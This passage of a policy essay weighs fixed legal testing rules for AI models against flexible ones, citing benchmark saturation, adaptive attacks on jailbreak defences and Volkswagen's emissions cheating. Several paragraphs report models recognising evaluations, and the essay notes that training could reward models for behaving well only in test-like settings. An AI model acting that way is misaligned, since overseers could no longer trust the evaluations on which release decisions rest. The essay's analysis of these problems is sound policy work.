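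There are still reasons for caution. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the newspaper had reported it, so outsiders can't know whether it would have volunteered the reason. It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, which made the loss easier to bear. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. To judge whether OpenAI had kept the same standard, readers would need both models' results on the same deception tests and the rate it had decided in advance to accept.

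By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company produced the documents outsiders rely on. It does not show that any particular report was false, and he is one departing employee whose colleagues may describe their experiences differently. OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a recent case of slowing down, but a company can stop one bad release and still pressure its staff in ways that cause them to miss the next.

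Someone with access to the internal records could help settle the matter by comparing them with the published reports. But Transluce, one of the assessors now embedded at OpenAI, is not allowed to publish results about models that the company uses only internally. If OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved it, that restriction would cover the model whose cancellation is the best public evidence that the testing works.

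## Do prescriptive testing rules freeze the field?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standard, which it could revise at any time. Testing standards written into law are harder to revise, so critics expect prescriptive rules to go out of date and hold back both AI and the methods for testing it.

Suppose a law requires developers to put the same 2,000 fraud questions to every new model. Critics argue that fraudsters would move from email to cloned voices within months, which the questions don't cover, and that the regulator would need two years to replace the questions. Meanwhile, developers would train their models to do well on the required questions. A start-up with a better way of finding fraud risks would struggle to sell it, because developers would have already spent their testing budgets. Small developers would also pay as much for the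 compulsory test as large ones. The critics conclude that the public would get less protection and fewer new products.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes the old "pacing problem", in which governments move slowly compared with the industries they regulate. She adds that red-teaming methods are largely improvised and keep shifting as models change. Drug regulators can rely on an established science of clinical trials, but governments have no equivalent for deciding how to red-team a model or what result to accept.

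Coglianese and Crum compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses a model to take orders, and a regulator could probably write a decent test for that use. The restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies, which the test does not cover. They expect "regulatory decay" in both prescriptive rules and performance standards. They also warn that firms may learn to score well on a required test without doing as much about the real problem. They think management-based rules leave firms free to innovate.

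Complaints about regulatory burden come mostly from industry. Help Net Security's *Red teaming*, an opinion piece that promotes bug bounties, blames the EU AI Act for extra bureaucracy. It also argues that rigid rules assume we already know how to limit AI's risks.

Coglianese and Crum mainly criticize rules on how to build a model, such as which algorithms a developer may use. Their case against prescriptive testing is weaker, because a regulator can write test questions about fraud without knowing how a model works internally. But whoever writes the questions still has to foresee the harm, and the restaurant example shows how easily they can miss it.

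### How quickly a fixed test fails

Some fixed tests are inadequate from the start. Researchers typically test defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions by using a fixed set of attacks or weak automated ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defences. Most of their designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

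The researchers tested each defence by itself, whereas a commercial chatbot usually has several layers of safeguards, so the 90% figure does not carry over to a product like GPT-6 Astra. It is still strong evidence against certifying a defence with a fixed list of attacks. Faster updates would not have solved the problem, because the original tests were already too weak when the designers ran them. A rule could instead require testers to adapt their attacks to each system and to have enough time and computing power to do so. That rule would also be prescriptive, and it could stay the same for years.

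Tests of ability wear out differently. A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models all get nearly the same high score, so that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the statistical uncertainty (standard error, SE) of that gap:

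*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, here 100, in place of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The standard error is then about 3.4 percentage points, *R* is about 0.6 and *S* is 0.70, just enough to count as high saturation. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be a third of a point and *S* would be almost zero.

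The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept much the same ranking, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

A benchmark's age made less difference to saturation than the critics' argument implies. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If these figures are roughly right, many tests become saturated within two years, about as long as China's standard took to go from first draft to taking effect.

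A saturated test can still be useful as a legal minimum. Nearly every new car passes the brake test, but the test still keeps bad brakes off the road. Saturation does more harm in tests of dangerous abilities. If every new model beats the experts on a virology test, the scores can't show which model needs the strongest safeguards. But *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of correctly solved questions still held clues to a model's ability, so a regulator should keep the transcripts as well as the scores.

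A prescribed test may also contain a plain mistake. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and judges whether the agents behaved safely. The benchmark labels 52.7% of the records unsafe. Its headline score, F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records but gives no credit for recognising safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models in the comparison. Another formula, balanced accuracy, would give that program 0.5, the same as guessing. Researchers can switch formulas quickly, but if a statute had named F1, the mistake might have lasted for years.

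### Models that recognise the test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments partly rely on evaluations in decisions about releasing models. Those evaluations are less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

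The method of measuring this awareness went out of date within about a year. In 2025, researchers picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same ones. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, so they chose questions separately for each model. A law requiring the 2025 questions would have made some models look less aware than they were.

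A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily notice one unprompted and behave better as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

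Flexible rules do not prevent models from suspecting that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in exercises that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute were free to design as they chose. But a fixed public test probably makes the problem worse, because its questions and format can end up in the next model's training data.

### How long the rules took

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a more capable model in eleven weeks. Most of the rules in earlier sections took much longer to write.

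| Text | Time |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | More than four years from the proposal of the Act to taking effect |
| EU code of practice | Nine months to draft |
| China's standard | 18 months from first draft to final text, and six more to take effect |
| Testing guidelines under the 2023 US order | Unfinished after almost 15 months |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | About two months |
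| California's criteria for IVOs | Up to 16 months from the signing of the law |

The critics are right that statutes adapt slowly. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 with particular uses of AI in mind. Hadfield recounts that the EU had to add requirements for generative models in the last stages because ChatGPT had come out since the proposal. Non-statutory codes and frameworks were faster, though the White House sacrificed public scrutiny for speed.

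Slow procedure is only part of the reason rules go out of date. The Chinese committee kept the same pass marks through every revision, perhaps because companies had already built their compliance around them or because nobody had better numbers to propose.

### Animal tests, headlamps and diesel cars

Other industries have had written testing rules for much longer. Drug Discovery & Development, a trade publication, dates the US mandate for testing drugs on animals to 1938. In December 2022 Congress replaced the reference to animal tests with "nonclinical tests", which can include human cell experiments, organ chips and computer models. On 21 September 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), issued a rule to bring its regulations into line. Supporters of the change had waited nearly four years for it, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock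 It In* (2026).

The old wording probably did less damage than those dates suggest. EARA, an association that defends the use of animals in research, points out that companies could already use non-animal methods before Congress acted. The FDA says its reviewers routinely consider such data when the method is reliable. Still, a company that read "animal tests" in the regulations had a reason to run them even when it had something better. FDA commissioner Marty Makary thinks animal tests have been poor at predicting whether a drug will be safe and effective in people. If he is right, some companies spent money on weak evidence because the regulations seemed to require it.

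The US rules on car headlamps kept a better product off the road. They were written for cars with one low beam and one high beam. Adaptive headlamps leave the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle another driver. Toyota asked the US road safety regulator to allow them in 2013, when they were already on sale in Europe. The regulator allowed them in February 2022, after Congress ordered it to. Even then, the American test differed from the European one, so carmakers could not simply switch on the lamps they sold abroad.

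AI testing rules are less likely than headlamp rules to exclude a better method. A car has one set of headlamps, so requiring the old kind ruled out the new kind, but a developer can put 2,000 required questions to a model and also hire a red team. The required test does harm by using up time and money, or by letting managers believe they have done enough.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of gaming a fixed test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test. The laboratory test followed a published pattern of speeds, so Volkswagen's engineers knew how to program the software to detect it. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide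 had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

The emissions limit was a performance-based rule, which left the design of the engine to Volkswagen. But every limit has to be measured, and the company cheated on the measurement. So replacing a prescriptive rule with a performance-based one does not remove the risk of gaming. Updating the laboratory test every year would not have helped either if each new version had been just as predictable. The same thing could happen with AI, even without a dishonest engineer, if training rewards a model for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

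### Who bears the cost

The effect on small companies depends more on the price of a test than on how the law describes it. If a compulsory test costs $500,000, a developer with $5 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on the test, while one with $5 billion spends 0.01%. The same would be true under a flexible rule. A management-based rule could cost a small developer more, because the developer would have to pay people to design a test and defend it to a regulator. China's minimum tests are cheap compared with a professional red team.

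Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold and the EU does, in effect, with its threshold for systemic risk. These thresholds protect most start-ups that build a product on someone else's model. They help a well-funded newcomer that trains a very large model less, but such a company can usually afford a test.

The effect on innovation is hard to measure. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the EU's computing threshold, but few developers are near it, and some may keep a model small to stay under it. Researchers could also count new products before and after a rule, but the count can rise for other reasons. China's register of services, for example, would probably have grown under almost any rule because the technology was improving so quickly. Innovation in testing itself is also worth measuring, for instance by checking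 whether evaluators keep publishing new methods once the law names an old one.

### The case for a written test

A rule that names a test is easier to enforce than a vague one. If the law requires 50 questions on a type of harm and a developer asked 30, an official can prove the violation by counting. Under the EU's wording, they could end up arguing over what counts as the "state of the art". A large developer can afford that argument, but a company of twelve people may not know whether it has complied, and might buy far more testing than it needs or stay out of the market. So vague rules can also hold back innovation, and they may favour the largest companies as much as fixed costs do. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge a similar weakness in liability law, where uncertainty about what a court will decide can weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

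Flexible rules also affect who decides how much risk is acceptable. When governments leave the details to developers and industry-led standards bodies, those groups end up choosing the level of risk for everyone else, which Hadfield calls a "democratic deficit". China's 90% pass mark is crude, but it is a public decision by a government, and anyone can see how many bad answers it permits. A developer's private judgement that its safeguards are good enough is much harder to dispute.

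Without a minimum, developers may also race to the bottom, as Amodei warned. Suppose two developers each think eight weeks of testing is sensible, but whoever launches first will win most of the customers. If one cuts testing to six weeks, the other has a reason to cut to four. The complaints about hurried testing of o3 are what one would expect from such a race. With a legal minimum of 20 business days, neither developer could test for less time than that. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may slacken if regulators stop paying attention, and a minimum gives a busy regulator something simple to check.

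A legal minimum testing period can become the norm. A testing team that wanted eight weeks would have to explain to its managers why the required four were not enough. Lawmakers should therefore make the minimum long enough for the hardest ordinary case and allow exceptions for minor updates, as the EU code does.

Finally, common tests allow people to compare models. Coglianese and Crum expect companies to compete more on safety if they have to publish results from the same tests in the same form. People can also use a common test to check whether a developer has kept its standard from one model to the next, which they cannot do if the red team changes its methods for each model. An old test can still be useful for these comparisons after it has become too weak to use in deciding whether a company may release a model.

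### Ways to keep a rule current

The European bank rules prescribe the testing process but not the techniques, so testers can use a new method of attack as soon as they hear of it. This is probably the best general way to keep rules from locking in outdated methods. But a lazy team can complete every step while trying only familiar attacks, and the regulator has to be skilled enough to notice.

A law can also refer to a standard that another body keeps up to date. American federal agencies normally have to name a particular edition, which freezes the method until the agency adopts a newer one. A law that refers to whichever edition is current avoids the delay but gives the standards body the power to change people's legal duties. Hadfield notes that the EU AI Act relies heavily on such bodies for its details. Developers have the most experts to send to standards meetings, so they would probably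 have the most influence over what the standards say.

A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule but not to improve it. For drug testing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would go further by giving the government one year to replace the references to animal tests in its regulations. The House passed the bill on 20 July 2026, and the FDA issued its own rule two months later. Pressure from Congress may have helped, but the timing could be a coincidence. A review also has to cover every layer of the rules, because the 2022 change to the statute left the old wording in the regulations.

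Under an expiry clause, a rule lapses unless officials renew it. If the clause covers the whole duty to test, developers who dislike the duty can escape it just by delaying the renewal. It would be safer to let only the testing method expire. After the expiry date, asking the 2,000 fraud questions would no longer count as compliance, but the developer would still have to show that it had tested competently for fraud.

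Progress in AI is uneven, so a fixed date for revising a test may come too early or too late. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance how they will revise or retire a benchmark once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. That works for ranking models, but a test of safeguards needs a different trigger, since all the models might pass because they are safe. A better sign that such a test has failed would be a serious attack succeeding against a model that had passed it.

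Regulators could also hide some questions and rotate them. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this, although they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and their four private ones were too few to show much. Hiding questions makes memorisation harder, but a model can still become good enough to answer questions it has never seen. Rotation also makes results from different years harder to compare, unless testers repeat some old questions or run older models on the new ones. Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Outsiders found the flaw in R-Judge's scoring because they could examine the benchmark. A developer that failed a secret test with the same flaw would have little chance of proving that the test was flawed.

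Hadfield's proposal would give private testing companies a commercial reason to keep up with new methods. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools already do. Private verifiers would compete to design the tests, and every developer would have to hire one. A verifier with a cheaper or better test would win customers, so investors would have a reason to fund research into testing. If a verifier's methods failed to achieve the outcome, the government could suspend or revoke its licence.

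This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, as it can with accidents per mile for self-driving cars. It cannot count the biological attacks that a model nearly made possible. Because the harm is rare, a verifier with lax tests could have a perfect record for years, and developers would meanwhile have a reason to choose it. Hadfield replies that a verifier would lose all its customers if it lost its licence, and that private regulators are probably no easier for industry to capture than public ones. But the threat of losing their certification did not keep the environmental auditors in Gujarat honest.

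Hadfield's scheme also requires enough verifiers. She compares it with FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers under government supervision, but FINRA has no competitor, and some critics think it has come to resemble a government agency. Few organisations can test an advanced model for biological risks today. If only three had licences and one lost its licence, its customers could not release new models until one of the other two had time for them, and officials would face heavy pressure to restore the licence.
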